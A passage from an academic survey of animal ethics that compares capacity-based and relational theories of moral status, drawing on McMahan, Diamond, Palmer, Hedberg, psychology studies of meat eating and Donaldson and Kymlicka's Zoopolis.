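Age creates another difficulty. Compared with a typical adult, every baby is badly off. If we compare people only with others their own age, losing one's memory at ninety is not a misfortune as long as most ninety-year-olds have lost theirs.

Nussbaum can avoid most of these objections because her norm reflects a judgement about which human abilities are central to a good life, not a statistical average. A common ability or a common decline need not be good. But McMahan also objects that such a norm assumes what it needs to prove, because it gives no reason to measure someone against abilities she could never have. Much depends on what the person could learn. The human norm gives teachers a reason to spend years helping a girl who might learn twenty signs, but for someone who could never learn any, it sets a goal that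 no amount of help can reach.

McMahan suggests measuring each individual against the best life its own capacities allow. He calls this ideal "equality of fortune". It would require people to make sure that the woman does as well relative to what is possible for her as others do relative to what is possible for them. He accepts that the ideal seems to cover animals too, though he thinks that in their case it mostly requires leaving them alone. But it does not support the belief that all humans have equal status. McMahan says that the woman may have less protection than other people against being sacrificed for others, which most readers will think a theory should rule out. He leaves the question for another paper.

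### Raising a person

Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum try to rule it out by combining capacities with relationships. As Timmerman and Fischer (2019) explain in *The Problem with Person-Rearing Accounts of Moral Status*, the theory holds that an adult with sophisticated cognitive capacities is a "self-standing person" and therefore has a high moral status. A baby may have no more ability than a grown dog, but she can take part in a relationship in which someone raises her to become such a person. Because the goal of that relationship is especially valuable, being able to take part in it gives the baby a higher status than the dog.

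Jaworska and Tannenbaum argue that the goal of raising the woman to be a self-standing person can guide her parents even though she will never become one. Her parents can use it as a standard for choosing the next-best thing, for instance by encouraging the emotional attachments that she can form. They have a duty to help her flourish, and for a human, flourishing includes becoming a self-standing person. A dog can flourish without becoming a self-standing person, so its owner has no such reason to raise it as one.

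This theory handles the abandoned infant better than Kittay's does, because the infant needs only the capacity for the relationship, even if nobody is raising her. But the theory still needs an account of flourishing. Jaworska and Tannenbaum leave two options open, and Timmerman and Fischer argue that both create problems.

One option is to appeal to a species norm. Timmerman and Fischer imagine a girl called Anomaly, whose parents are human but whose DNA has mutated so much that she belongs to a new species. She looks like any other child, but her mind will never develop beyond that of an average two-year-old. On a species norm, becoming a self-standing person is not part of her flourishing because she isn't human, so she has a lower status than a human child with the same mind and prospects. Defenders could reply that what matters is looking human, or having human parents. The first answer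 makes status depend on appearance. The second implies that if a woman gave birth to a puppy, the puppy would have the interests of a human.

On the other option, an individual's flourishing depends on the highest capacities its genes ever gave it the potential to develop. Suppose two babies have equally severe disabilities, one because of her genes and the other because something went wrong later in her development. Only the second ever had the potential to become a self-standing person, so only she gets the higher status. This is a serious problem for a theory meant to protect disabled people, because many severe cognitive disabilities are genetic.

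Timmerman and Fischer also imagine a puppy called Briefly. A scientist edits his genes so that he could grow into a person, but soon reverses the edit. He grows up as an ordinary dog, and it is hard to believe that he has a higher status than other dogs because he once had the potential to become a person. Jaworska and Tannenbaum could say that such a short-lived potential does not count, but they would have to say how long a potential must last to count.

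The person-rearing theory does not give ordinary animals higher standing, and is not meant to. Timmerman and Fischer warn that loosening it to include Anomaly could have odd results. If strong moral reasons are enough to let her parents raise her as a person, then a man whose dying relative begged him to bring up his dog as a person could give the dog higher status by trying.

### Harms that nobody feels

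Monsó and Grimm mention the person-rearing theory as one way for an individualist to treat being human as morally relevant. They also answer Crary more simply, by keeping individualism and giving up the narrow theory of harm that often goes with it.

They use Diamond's example of a court that convicts a man with a severe cognitive disability of a crime requiring an intention he could not have formed. The less capable he is of forming it, the more obvious the injustice and the stronger his complaint, so a fact about his individual capacities explains why the conviction wrongs him. Similarly, a patient with Alzheimer's disease has a stronger complaint against being exploited because her condition makes her more vulnerable. Someone who accepts that harms can be unfelt can also say that ridicule harms a person who does not notice it.

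This is a good reply to the charge that individualists must always give less consideration to people with lower capacities. It also strengthens the case for animals. If unnoticed mockery can harm a disabled man, it is hard to deny that it can harm Gruen's chimpanzee. But because the reply applies to both, it does not explain why the man should have a higher status than the chimpanzee.

McMahan thinks the arguments against hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter to well-being, are decisive. He counts knowledge, achievement and deep personal relationships as goods in themselves, although Monsó and Grimm describe him as a utilitarian and include his theory among those that go wrong through a narrow account of value. His broader view makes the equality problem worse for him, because people with the most severe cognitive disabilities have no access to many of these goods. The reply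 is therefore incomplete, since a wider theory of harm can explain why mocking the woman wrongs her, but not why her life should have the same protection as everyone else's.

### Valuing human life

Hans-Johann Glock defends a capacity-based account and faces the same problem. In a 2013 essay, he says the rational way to determine an animal's moral status is to look at its morally relevant properties, which he takes to be mainly mental capacities, and he concludes that animals have some moral status. In an epilogue, he adds that humans owe one another obligations of a different order because they can share ideas, responsibilities and aspirations in a way that no animal can.

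This seems to leave out the woman, who cannot share ideas either. Glock replies that the interaction need not be so intellectual, since facial expressions, gestures and posture can be quite simple but still distinctively human. He also mentions that other humans "begat and gave birth to" people with severe cognitive disabilities. He writes, "We are human beings, and we value human life", and says "so be it" if that makes someone a speciesist.

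Burley argues that this brings Glock close to Diamond, whose approach he rejects. Some people cannot make or recognise the expressions Glock has in mind, and people in a permanent coma cannot communicate at all. Glock allows that vulnerability can give even a plant, which has needs but no mind, some moral weight, but only a little. With no capacities left to appeal to, he can rely only on the fact that humans care about human life, which is where Diamond starts. Burley also considers a reading on which Glock bases status on the capacities normal for a species. This would rescue Glock's argument, but Burley points out that Glock did not adopt it in his writing or when the two discussed the paper in 2019.

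Burley is right that Glock's last step does not follow from Glock's theory of capacities. Whether that step amounts to Diamond's view depends on what it means. It may just report that humans care about their own kind, in which case it gives humans, but not McMahan's Martians, a reason to protect the woman. That report is not true of everyone, since Burley concedes that some people do not feel responsible for people with cognitive disabilities.

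Diamond makes the stronger claim that a person who will never reason still has a human life to lead, and that people can recognise this through imagination without first finding a property that all humans share. For example, someone may be moved when a person with a severe disability responds to music. McMahan asks what such a person has that his dog lacks, apart from human biology, and notes that responding to music is the sort of capacity his own theory can count. Diamond would say that he is still looking for a property. That describes his approach fairly, but it does not explain what mistake someone makes by failing to see the disabled person as Diamond does.

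The two philosophers also differ over animals. Glock's remark about valuing human life gives animals no moral status beyond what their capacities already give them. Diamond thinks people can see animals as fellow creatures too, so valuing human life can lead people to care about animals, though it doesn't necessarily give them a reason to stop eating meat.

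## Whether practices reveal or distort what animals are owed

Diamond thinks people can learn to see animals as fellow creatures by drawing on ways of thinking they already have. But their existing practices also include factory farming, and most of them buy the eggs and meat it produces. If moral thinking has to start from shared practices, it is unclear how anyone could use it to condemn a practice that nearly everyone supports.

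### The charge of conservatism

Critics accuse practice-based accounts of conservatism because, they say, such accounts can only endorse existing customs. A related charge is relativism. If right and wrong depend on a society's practices, keeping hens in tiny cages could be wrong in one country and acceptable in another.

The philosopher Elisa Aaltola, whom Linder quotes, warns that without impartial principles the "nature of normativity is lost", meaning that we could no longer distinguish what people do from what they ought to do. She also complains that ethics would turn into sociology. A sociologist can report that people mourn their cats and eat hens, but that doesn't settle whether they should.

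Linder finds similar worries in Korsgaard (2022), in *Valuing animals, nature, and our own animal nature*, and in Todd May's *Moral Individualism, Moral Relationalism, and Obligations to Non‐human Animals*. The danger is that if the veterinarian should look after her daughter's rabbit simply because people look after pets, the same reasoning would let a farmer slaughter his cows because people slaughter livestock.

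Factory farming is a good test because it has standards of its own. Managers of caged-hen sheds judge one another by how many eggs they get for a given amount of feed and how many birds die. Someone who had learned about hens only in such a shed could criticise a careless manager, but would have no obvious reason to object to the cages.

Korsgaard's theory does provide such a reason. In *Précis of Fellow Creatures* (2022), she argues that whatever is important must be important to someone, so there is no point of view from which people as such matter more than hens. She gives moral standing to every sentient being, and concludes that people should not eat animals, even from humane farms, or experiment on them. She allows people to keep pets and working animals only if this is compatible with the animals' own good and social institutions don't leave the animals wholly at the mercy of individual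 people. She can therefore accept or reject a custom regardless of how many people follow it.

To match this, defenders of practices need something that prompts people to reconsider the cages, and a standard by which people can tell whether their new view of hens is better than the old one.

### Conflicts that people notice without a theory

Monsó and Grimm think people could have discovered that slavery and burning "witches" were wrong even if practice had been their only resource for criticism, because children and adults who know no moral philosophy criticise other people's practices all the time. If criticism depended on theory, societies without philosophers could not have had moral problems or made moral progress, which is absurd.

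They add that practices contain more conflict than critics suppose. Suppose a breeder asks a veterinarian to put down a healthy puppy because its coat is the wrong colour. A survey by Hartnack and colleagues found that Austrian veterinarians have clear views about such cases and suffer moral stress when an owner presses them to agree. Their profession requires them both to serve owners and to protect patients, and here they cannot do both, so they can feel this stress without being utilitarians. Veterinarians face a similar conflict when the authorities order them to cull healthy animals during an outbreak of a disease that can spread to people.

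This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that people inside a practice never question it. However, the puppy has an advantage over the hen, because the veterinarian already thinks of it as her patient, while the manager of the shed may feel no conflict. The fact that people criticise a practice also does not show that they are right, since many people without any moral theory have objected to women voting.

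Monsó and Grimm can reply that they don't rule out principles. They follow the American philosopher John Dewey, who saw moral principles as tools for analysing a situation rather than commands, and they say that people can use principles to help determine whether a cull is justified. But a principle that can be used this way is already a standard, which people could use to criticise a practice as well as to make decisions within it. The conflict a veterinarian feels can prompt her to look for such a principle.

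### The laboratory mouse

Deininger, Aigner and Grimm (2022), in *Resisting Moral Conservatism with Difficulties of Reality*, use experiences like the following to answer the charge of conservatism. A scientist who has worked with mice for years may think of them as delicate instruments. Then, perhaps after reading about how mice feel pain, she finds she can't think of the animal in her hand that way any more.

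They take the idea of a "difficulty of reality" from Diamond, who uses the phrase for experiences in which something resists a person's usual ways of thinking. One of her examples is a Ted Hughes poem about a photograph of six smiling young men, all of whom are now dead. The speaker cannot reconcile their deaths with how alive they look.

According to Deininger and colleagues, people sort animals into compartments such as pet, vermin, livestock and research tool. These compartments usually stay separate in everyday life, so a scientist can spoil her pet mouse in the evening and use up a cage of mice at work the next day. A difficulty of reality breaks down this separation. The scientist no longer sees the laboratory mouse as a tool but doesn't yet see it as a fellow creature, and she has to work out what it is to her.

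She does this using the rule that one should treat equals equally and unequals unequally. Deininger and colleagues call this rule a basic moral certainty, meaning that nobody can sensibly doubt it because all moral thinking already relies on it. The philosopher Nigel Pleasants had proposed more substantial certainties, such as the wrongness of killing. Deininger and colleagues reject his proposal because people do argue about killing, for example in self-defence, in euthanasia or for food. Their own rule has no content, so the scientist must decide in which respects mice and people are equal, and they suggest vulnerability. If she values a mouse's vulnerability as much as a person's, she may find that her usual reasons for making mice suffer are no longer good enough.

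The experience can prompt a change but does not guarantee one. Deininger and colleagues acknowledge that other people may handle the same mice and feel nothing unusual, and that the scientist may slip back into her old way of thinking. Such an experience could also weaken someone's concern for animals. A farmer's son who has grown fond of a calf may be shaken when he watches his father slaughter it, and decide that his fondness was childish.

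The rule about equals is a standard, but the manager of the hen shed can accept it and say that hens and people are unequal. The argument therefore depends on choosing vulnerability as the basis for equality. Deininger and colleagues describe this choice as an act of valuing that biology doesn't force on anyone. They also write that the mouse's vulnerability is "in the world" and makes a claim on people. If the choice is only an act of valuing, a scientist who values intelligence instead makes no mistake. If vulnerability makes a claim on her whatever she values, the standard comes from a fact about the mouse, which is much closer to Singer's view.

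In another article in Linder's thesis, Linder and Grimm argue that no current account of moral certainty gives moral thought a secure foundation. Linder says that such a foundation would have to be universally shared and stop a sceptic from always asking for a further reason. The thesis wrongly lists Deininger and colleagues among those who treat the wrongness of killing or cheating as certain. But the objection still partly applies to them, because a sceptic who accepts their rule can ask why vulnerability is the respect that counts.

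Deininger and colleagues have a better answer to the claim that starting from a form of life means keeping everything in it. They quote Pleasants, who argues that the modern institutions of animal exploitation are not essential to the human form of life, and that people could abolish them with little loss to their own well-being. If he is right, defenders of practice-based accounts can hold that all moral thinking begins within human life and still call for the end of factory farming, though they still need a reason to do so.

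### Using the treatment of cats to criticise the treatment of hens

Veterinarians now transplant kidneys into cats and give dogs blood from canine donors. Meanwhile, factory farming treats other animals as objects on an unprecedented scale. In *How to Recognize Animals' Vulnerability*, Huth (2020) argues that critics can use this contrast, because people who keep cats already know another way to treat an animal.

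Huth calls this approach immanent critique, a term from Critical Theory, a tradition of social criticism. Immanent critics bring out conflicts among the norms that a society's members already follow, rather than judging the society by outside principles. Singer would treat the difference between the cat and the hen as an inconsistency to remove, but Huth also sees it as a source of alternatives.

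Huth bases duties to animals on their vulnerability, and thinks that social roles affect how well people notice it. He accepts that Aaltola's complaint about relativism has some justification against earlier relational theories, and wants to improve on them. He doubts that a "total" critique is possible, because nobody can look at all human practices from outside them. But he thinks that no role fully determines how people see an animal. For example, someone who deals with a particular dairy cow can hardly go on seeing her as only a resource.

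In a society that keeps both cats and hens, this method gives people a reason to reconsider the cages, but it doesn't settle which practice they should change. They could remove the conflict by caring less about cats, just as someone could satisfy the argument from species overlap by treating disabled humans worse. Huth can answer that the treatment of hens should change, because treating an animal as a mere thing ignores its vulnerability and its own point of view, whereas treating it as a companion does not. This is a good answer, but the treatment of cats only prompts people to look at hens again, and the standard for treating hens comes from what hens are like.

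Huth does not want people to treat all animals alike, either. He agrees that someone who finds a drowning wood mouse should rescue it, just as she should rescue a puppy. But he cannot imagine laws and veterinary services that give mice and pigeons the same care as dogs. He also thinks that a person should save a child she has never met before her own puppy, even if the child has a severe cognitive disability. He concludes that some differences in treatment are reasonable, but by no means all.

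Most people would agree, but Huth gives no clear test for which differences are reasonable. A defender of factory farming could claim that the difference between cats and hens is reasonable. Huth also observes that research on animal minds since the Second World War has made people more sensitive to animals and helped change the law. As he says, such research doesn't change practices by itself, but it is an example of criticism that drew on evidence about capacities.

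### What is wrong with eating pets

To explain why it is wrong to eat a pet dog, a utilitarian needs the principle that people should bring about as much happiness as possible and the fact that the dog is sentient. That it is a pet matters only indirectly, for instance because its owner would be upset. In *What Is Wrong with Eating Pets?*, a 2023 article that forms part of the thesis, Linder and Herwig Grimm contrast this with the answer a follower of Wittgenstein might give, that a pet is simply not something to eat.

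On the second view, a person who asks for a further reason has not understood what a pet is. This seems to describe many owners well, since they would be appalled at the idea of eating their dog even if it had died by accident.

One objection is that the word "pet" explains why people don't eat their dogs but doesn't justify it. Linder and Grimm present the Wittgensteinian reply that the concept both describes and evaluates, so anyone who uses it properly already has a reason to treat the animal in certain ways. But "livestock" seems to work the same way. If "it's a pet" is enough to justify sparing the dog, it is hard to see why "it's livestock" isn't enough to justify killing the hen. The reply therefore makes the charge of conservatism harder to avoid.

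The article's main proposal is about method. If people's reasons come from the concepts they live by, philosophers need to know what those concepts are. Linder and Grimm complain that Wittgensteinians have relied on novels, poems, anecdotes and their own assumptions. Diamond says that people let pets into their houses, while Craig Taylor, another Wittgensteinian, contrasts pets with disabled people by saying that pets live in something like a kennel in the yard. Diamond and Taylor can't both be describing pets in general, and some people keep horses or chickens as pets.

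Social scientists can do better by asking people. When researchers in the United Kingdom asked what distinguishes a pet from other animals, the answers varied. Studies in Israel found that some owners treat their pets as children, and some American families describe a pet as the "glue" that holds them together. Linder and Grimm suggest similar research on euthanasia. An owner may see the dog as a family member while the veterinarian sees a patient, and a farmer may see a sick cow as a source of income.

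Such research would make practice-based accounts more accurate. It could also uncover conflicts that nobody in a practice has mentioned, such as unease among workers in hen sheds. But a survey showing that every worker thought of hens as egg machines would only record the problem. Linder and Grimm accept that describing what people think is not yet ethics. The ethicist has to ask whether a way of thinking about an animal is appropriate, and might suggest that a supposed pest is more like a noisy neighbour. Linder and Grimm don't say what would make one of these ideas more appropriate than the other, so the research gives ethicists better opportunities to criticise a practice but no standard for judging it.

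In an earlier paper, Linder and Grimm show how a practice can keep people from asking certain questions. Before approving an experiment, reviewers weigh the harm to the animals against the expected benefits. Linder and Grimm compare the reviewers to people looking at the drawing that can be seen as a duck or as a rabbit, but never as both at once. While the reviewers weigh a mouse's pain against a possible drug, they see the mouse as an instrument, so they cannot ask whether it is unjust to use the mouse at all. This criticism is valuable and comes from close attention to a practice, but it doesn't settle whether mice have rights.

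By the end of the thesis, Linder no longer needs ordinary conceptions to justify how people treat animals, and accepts that they can be tested against animals' capacities. If Regan is right that some animals are subjects of a life, people may go on treating such an animal as a pet or a pest only in ways that respect it. They would have to stop giving the animal any role that makes respect impossible. This provides a standard for judging the hen shed, but it comes from a capacity-based account.

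### The cow and the baby

Monsó and Grimm reply that capacity-based accounts depend on practices too. They argue that comparing cows with babies, who also lack a concept of death, persuades people only because they already cherish babies.

Monsó and Grimm say the same about the argument against speciesism. It relies on an analogy with racism and sexism, so it would not persuade someone who saw nothing wrong with those.

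If they are right, philosophers such as Singer cannot claim to judge practices entirely from outside. Even a simple argument from pain starts from the premise that it is morally significant to hurt a human who can feel pain, which biologists can't establish. It then adds that some animals can feel pain too, which biologists can establish, and concludes that hurting those animals is also morally significant.

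Korsgaard would object to using a baby as the example, because she thinks a baby is a being at an early stage of life, not a special kind of being that lacks reason. A baby without a concept of death will normally acquire one, whereas a cow will not. For this reason she rejects the usual argument from species overlap, although she agrees that animals have moral standing.

Korsgaard's own argument starts from the value that people place on their own good, so it doesn't mention babies. Monsó and Grimm could reply that this is still something people do. It is, but people pursue their own good in every society, including those that cage hens. Her argument therefore doesn't depend on local custom in a way that would make it conservative.

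The example also shows more about persuasion than about truth. In a society that left unwanted newborns outdoors to die, comparing cows with babies would have persuaded few people, but the newborns would have suffered just as much. Capacity theorists should therefore be modest about how they reached their conclusions, even though a cow's pain mattered before anyone made the comparison.

### How seeing an animal as food affects judgements of its mind

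Many people are uneasy about loving dogs while eating pigs. Simon Coghlan's *Moral Individualism and Relationalism* (2016) notes that Todd May's position seems to justify this unease, but argues that May's view of moral reasons is too reductive. Psychologists have studied the same unease by examining how people who like animals manage to eat them.

In 2011 Boyka Bratanova, Steve Loughnan and Brock Bastian published *The Effect of Categorization as Food on the Perceived Moral Standing of Animals*. They asked people to read about a tree kangaroo in Papua New Guinea, and varied whether the description presented the animal as food, whether it died, and whether humans were responsible for its death. People who read that it was food thought it less able to suffer, and this was associated with less moral concern for it. Neither the animal's death nor human responsibility for it had this effect.

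Loughnan, Nick Haslam and Bastian had run a more direct test a year earlier, in *The Role of Meat Consumption in the Denial of Moral Status and Mind to Meat Animals*. They gave some participants dried beef and others nuts, then asked about their concern for animals in general and about a cow's moral status and mind. Those who had eaten beef felt less obliged to show concern for animals and gave the cow a lower moral status. Eating beef also reduced the mental states they attributed to the cow, but only indirectly.

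The two experiments suggest that people made these judgements in different orders. In the kangaroo study, people seem to have judged that the animal was less able to suffer and therefore cared less about it. In the beef study, they seem to have judged first that the cow had lower moral status and then that it had less of a mind. Capacity theorists recommend the opposite of this second order, establishing the facts about an animal's mind before working out what people owe it. However, the evidence for either order is weak, because the psychologists inferred it from statistical patterns among answers that each person gave in one sitting.

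The general effect has been replicated in a closely related case. In *Don't Mind Meat?* (2012), Bastian, Loughnan, Haslam and Helena Radke asked people to rate 32 animals and found that they attributed less of a mind to the animals they considered more edible. In a second study, meat eaters attributed less of a mind to a cow or a sheep after reading that it was going to slaughter than after reading that it was going to another field. *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* (2024), by Tyler Jacobs and colleagues, repeated both studies with a much larger sample and found the same patterns, although the effect of mentioning slaughter was small.

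Defenders of capacity-based accounts can read these findings as evidence of bias. Describing a kangaroo as food does not change its nervous system, so two groups who disagree about how much the same animal can suffer can't both be right. On this reading, people underestimate an animal's capacity to suffer when they think of it as food, even though that capacity should make them hesitate to eat it. That would be a strong reason not to treat ordinary conceptions such as "livestock" as a guide to what people owe animals.

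Defenders of practice-based accounts can answer that everyone in the experiment had some conception of the kangaroo. Those who did not read about food presumably pictured a wild animal, and people have many associations with wild animals too. Huth makes a similar point about science. He thinks people understand animals' capacities in terms of what matters to humans, so researchers who look for reasoning in animals are looking for something human in them. On this reading, the experiment's findings support Crary's claim that people always need some sense of what matters in an animal's life before they can see its mind.

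These readings are compatible. People may always see animals through some practice, and some practices may still give them a worse view than others. The kangaroo experiment can't show which group was closer to the truth, since the people who didn't read about food may have overestimated the animal's capacity to suffer. Finding out would require studying kangaroos. The evidence that cows can suffer is very good, so someone who thinks a cow feels less because he has just eaten beef is almost certainly mistaken. Crary can accept this, but she then has to explain how people can recognise which ways of seeing are misleading.

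A later set of studies offers one way to recognise them. In *When Meat Gets Personal, Animals' Minds Matter Less* (2016), Jared Piazza and Loughnan told people how intelligent certain animals were. This affected the moral standing people gave to tapirs and to an invented animal, but not the standing they gave to pigs. The participants evidently thought that intelligence mattered, but ignored it for an animal that many people eat. A critic can object to this by the participants' own standard, so it is a particularly good case for Huth's immanent critique. The same criticism would have no force against someone who thinks that neither intelligence nor pain ever matters.

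Children have had less time than adults to learn adult practices. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (2021), Matti Wilks, Lucius Caviola, Guy Kahane and Paul Bloom compared children aged five to nine with adults. In two preregistered studies, they presented a total of 622 participants with dilemmas about saving either humans or animals. Many children valued a dog's life as much as a human's, and they often chose to save several dogs over one person. They valued pigs less, but most still chose ten pigs over one person. Almost all the adults chose to save one human even over a hundred dogs or pigs.

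In *The Development of Speciesism* (2022), Luke McGuire, Sally Palmer and Nadira Faber found a similar difference among 479 participants. Children aged nine to eleven were less likely than two groups of adults to class farm animals as food. They also thought people should treat farm animals better, and found eating meat less acceptable.

Wilks and colleagues conclude that people probably learn from their society to rank humans far above animals. A capacity theorist may see this as evidence that society teaches a prejudice, but people also have to learn that slavery is wrong, so a belief can be both learned and true. Perhaps the adults in the study understood better than a five-year-old what a person loses by dying. The children also do not show what people would think without any practices, since they already preferred dogs, which they are more likely to have at home, to pigs.

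## Capacities for basic duties, relations for further ones

Many philosophers think that capacities and relations both matter. They usually say that an animal's capacities determine what everyone owes it, such as not hurting it, while its relations to particular people or communities create further duties. On this view, relations can add to what people owe an animal but can't reduce it.

*Relational Approaches to Animal Ethics and the Intuition of Differential Obligations* (Henderson 2012) describes three rabbits, each with a badly broken leg. A hiker finds a wild one on the second day of a week-long trek. Someone out for a walk finds a feral one in a neighbourhood park. The third is a pet that hurt itself in the furnace room while its owner was cleaning its cage. All three will suffer and die without help. Henderson thinks most people would say that the owner has a strong duty to help her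 pet, but that helping the wild rabbit would be commendable but not strictly required. Opinions differ about the feral one.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the hiker would have to give up his trek, while the owner would only be late for a charity event. But the intuition probably holds even if both would have to give up the same amount. People would blame an owner who left her rabbit in pain to go to the event more than a stranger who left a wild rabbit in pain to do so.

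The owner can have a stronger duty to her pet without the pet having a higher moral status, and McMahan could count that duty as an agent-relative reason. Henderson compares the owner to a parent, who must not torture any child but has a stronger duty to feed her own than to feed orphans in a distant country.

### Warren's seven principles

Mary Anne Warren developed one of the most detailed combinations in her 1997 book on moral status. Of her seven principles, the first three rest on a being's intrinsic properties and the other four on relations.

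| Principle | What it asks of moral agents | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Respect for life | Do not kill or harm living things without good reason | The reason must not violate principles 2–7 |
| 2. Anti-cruelty | Do not kill sentient beings or make them suffer, unless nothing else would serve a goal that is important to humans or to others whose status exceeds what sentience alone gives | The goal must be consistent with principles 3–7 |
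| 3. Agent's rights | Respect the full and equal basic rights of all moral agents, including life and liberty | None stated |
| 4. Human rights | Respect the same rights in sentient humans who are not moral agents | Their own capacities, and principle 3 |
| 5. Ecological | Give a stronger status to living things that are important to their ecosystems, and possibly to species and habitats | Principles 1–4 |
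| 6. Interspecific | Give a stronger status to animals that belong to mixed communities | Principles 1–5 |
| 7. Transitivity of respect | Respect other agents' views about what has moral status | Principles 1–6, and what is feasible and permissible |

The anti-cruelty principle protects all three of the veterinarian's rabbits. The interspecific principle gives her daughter's pet a stronger status, because it belongs to a household of people and animals. The transitivity principle gives even a neighbour who dislikes rabbits some reason to respect the girl's attachment to it. The ecological principle could strengthen the garden rabbit's status if the local foxes depend on rabbits, but it would not do so in a country where rabbits are destroying the native plants.

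Warren's human rights principle also gives a woman with a severe cognitive disability the same rights as anyone else. Most people want a theory to reach this conclusion, but the principle states it without explaining why belonging to a human community gives a sentient human full rights and a dog only a somewhat stronger status.

The interspecific principle holds only within the limits of the anti-cruelty principle, but it also affects what those limits allow, so the anti-cruelty principle doesn't simply outrank it. Suppose someone wants to kill a wild rabbit to feed her cat. The interspecific principle can't override the anti-cruelty principle to justify this. But the anti-cruelty principle permits killing for goals that are important to beings with a higher status than sentience alone gives, and the interspecific principle gives the cat such a status. The cat's membership in the household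 therefore counts, and its owner has to judge how important the meal is and whether some other food would do.

### Making an animal dependent

Warren lets relations strengthen an animal's status, but Clare Palmer thinks they only add duties. Her book *Animal Ethics in Context* (2010) opens with two events, which Hedberg retells in *Animals, Relations, and the Laissez-Faire Intuition*. In 2007, thousands of migrating wildebeest drowned after choosing a dangerous place to cross Kenya's Mara River. Nobody objected to the tourists who stood and watched, or thought they should have helped the animals find a safer crossing. In 2009, a family in Buckinghamshire, England, neglected 146 horses, ponies and donkeys. Thirty-two died, and the rest suffered from dehydration, starvation and infections. People were quick to condemn the family.

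Wildebeest and horses can both suffer, so a theory based only on capacities has trouble explaining why failing to help the horses was wrong but failing to help the wildebeest was not. The common reaction is that people should look after domesticated animals and leave wild ones alone, which Palmer calls the "laissez-faire intuition." In her view, an animal's sentience is enough to give everyone a duty not to harm it, whether it is wild or tame, so it would have been wrong to drive the wildebeest into the river for fun. A duty to assist an animal requires something more, usually that people have made it vulnerable or dependent.

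Palmer argues for this in *Attfield and Animals* by asking why parents must care for their own children. Shared genes are a poor reason, and anyone who accepted it would find it hard to reject racial preferences. A better reason is that parents are usually in the best position to help their child flourish. Palmer accepts this but thinks it also matters that the parents chose to create a being that cannot look after itself. If they neglect the child, they are to blame in a way that a neighbour who could have adopted it is not.

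The child has moral status because of its capacities, and its parents brought it into existence in a dependent state. Much the same is true of domesticated animals. People breed them deliberately, and breeding has shaped their bodies, coats, temperaments and susceptibility to disease. Unlike most children, these animals never outgrow their dependence. Palmer extends the argument to wild animals that people have made vulnerable, for instance by destroying their habitat.

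This explains the case of the horses well, and it has a surprising consequence for farming. Hedberg observes that people think they have stronger duties to assist domesticated animals than wild ones, yet are more willing to confine and kill the domesticated ones. If relations only add duties, a farmer owes his hens food and care in addition to everything he owes a wild bird, and he cannot excuse treating them worse on the grounds that they are livestock.

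One objection is that most people have never bred an animal. Palmer replies that most people benefit from breeding and are involved in it in various ways, and that this gives them at least weak responsibilities. Her reply is plausible for someone who buys eggs but less so for a lifelong vegan who finds an abandoned dog, though many people would expect the vegan to do more for the dog than for a fox.

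The environmental philosopher Robin Attfield, whom Palmer criticises, would object more fundamentally. He is a consequentialist who thinks every living thing, even a tree, can flourish, and people should follow whatever practices lead to the most flourishing overall. He considers relations an arbitrary basis for duties and worries that people who rely on them will disregard beings they have no relations with. Palmer answers that the relations she has in mind only add to the protection an animal already has. She also thinks it is no more arbitrary to owe something to an animal one has made dependent than to owe compensation to a person one has injured.

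Attfield could recommend nearly the same behaviour without mentioning relations, because domesticated animals are often needier and easier to help, and people who interfere in ecosystems may do more harm than good. Palmer doubts that these facts will always rule out intervening in the wild. Wildlife managers have become much better at tracking animals, preventing disease and controlling breeding, and national park managers need some policy on the animals there even if many pets elsewhere are hungry. Singer wrote in 1973 that interfering with wildlife would be right if people could be reasonably certain that it would greatly reduce killing and suffering in the long run.

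Palmer's best example is a house where a cat is hungry and so are some mice that have chewed their way in for the winter. She thinks that someone who bred the cat and kept it indoors owes it food in a way that they don't owe the mice food. She also thinks that killing the mice would matter morally and that feeding them would be permissible. A consequentialist could reply that the cat is shut in and the mice can look for food elsewhere. But even if the mice have nowhere else to look, the owner still seems to wrong the cat by letting it starve, and it is much less clear that the owner wrongs the mice.

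### Whether people owe wild animals any help

Palmer also makes the stronger claim that people have no duty to help a wild animal if they did nothing to cause its trouble. Hedberg accepts most of her theory but rejects this claim.

Palmer draws on two thought experiments from political philosophy. Robert Nozick imagined ten Robinson Crusoes who live alone on separate islands and learn by radio that some of them are much better off than others. He thought justice doesn't require the lucky ones to share. Thomas Pogge imagined that we discover very badly off people on Venus, whom we could easily help. He thought that doing nothing would not be unjust, because we had no part in their misery, but that it would violate a duty of beneficence. Hedberg therefore argues that if wild animals are like the Venusians, people have a weak duty to help them. Nozick's example doesn't count against this, because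 he was discussing only justice.

Singer's example of a child drowning in a shallow pond poses more difficulty for Palmer's view. A passer-by must wade in, even though he has never met the child and will get his clothes muddy. Palmer suggests that he has this duty to the child but not to a drowning wild animal because all humans belong to a global community, with shared institutions, trade and an ability to justify themselves to one another. Hedberg replies that a passer-by would also have had to save a drowning child many centuries ago, before any such community existed, because knowing that the child will otherwise die is enough to create the duty.

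This reply is convincing, and it reveals a gap in the view that capacities ground basic duties and relations ground further ones. If a rabbit's capacity to suffer gives a stranger a reason not to hurt it, it is hard to see why that capacity would give him no reason to help it. Many people think that harming is worse than failing to help, but that would only make the reason to help weaker.

Hedberg calls his alternative the "Gradient View". On this view, everyone has a weak duty to help wild animals, which typically applies only when they are in great need and helping requires little sacrifice. The duty becomes stronger if people have harmed the animals. He illustrates the weak duty with a squirrel that is dying slowly after a predator's attack, when someone nearby could easily kill it quickly. Palmer suggests that a virtuous person would do so even without a duty. But a virtuous person might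 also decide not to meddle with nature, so Hedberg thinks a duty explains the case better.

The tourists in Kenya can still be blameless on this view, since a few people could hardly have redirected thousands of wildebeest. But the view makes it harder to defend a general policy of leaving nature alone. If a government could cheaply use bait to vaccinate wild rabbits against a painful disease, the weak duty might well apply.

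### Citizens, denizens and sovereign communities

Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka also start from duties that people owe to every sentient animal, but they derive the further duties from membership in political communities. They set out the theory in *Zoopolis* (2011), and Donaldson and Kymlicka (2013) defend it in *A Defense of Animal Citizens and Sovereigns*. All animals have an inviolable right that people not harm or kill them for human benefit. Their other rights depend on how they are related to human society:

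- Domesticated animals are citizens of a society that they share with people, with rights to health care and political representation.
- Wild animals that live apart from people have sovereignty over their territory, so people must stop expanding into it.
- "Liminal" animals, such as mice and crows, live among people without being domesticated. They are denizens, who may live there but do not take part in the shared scheme of cooperation.

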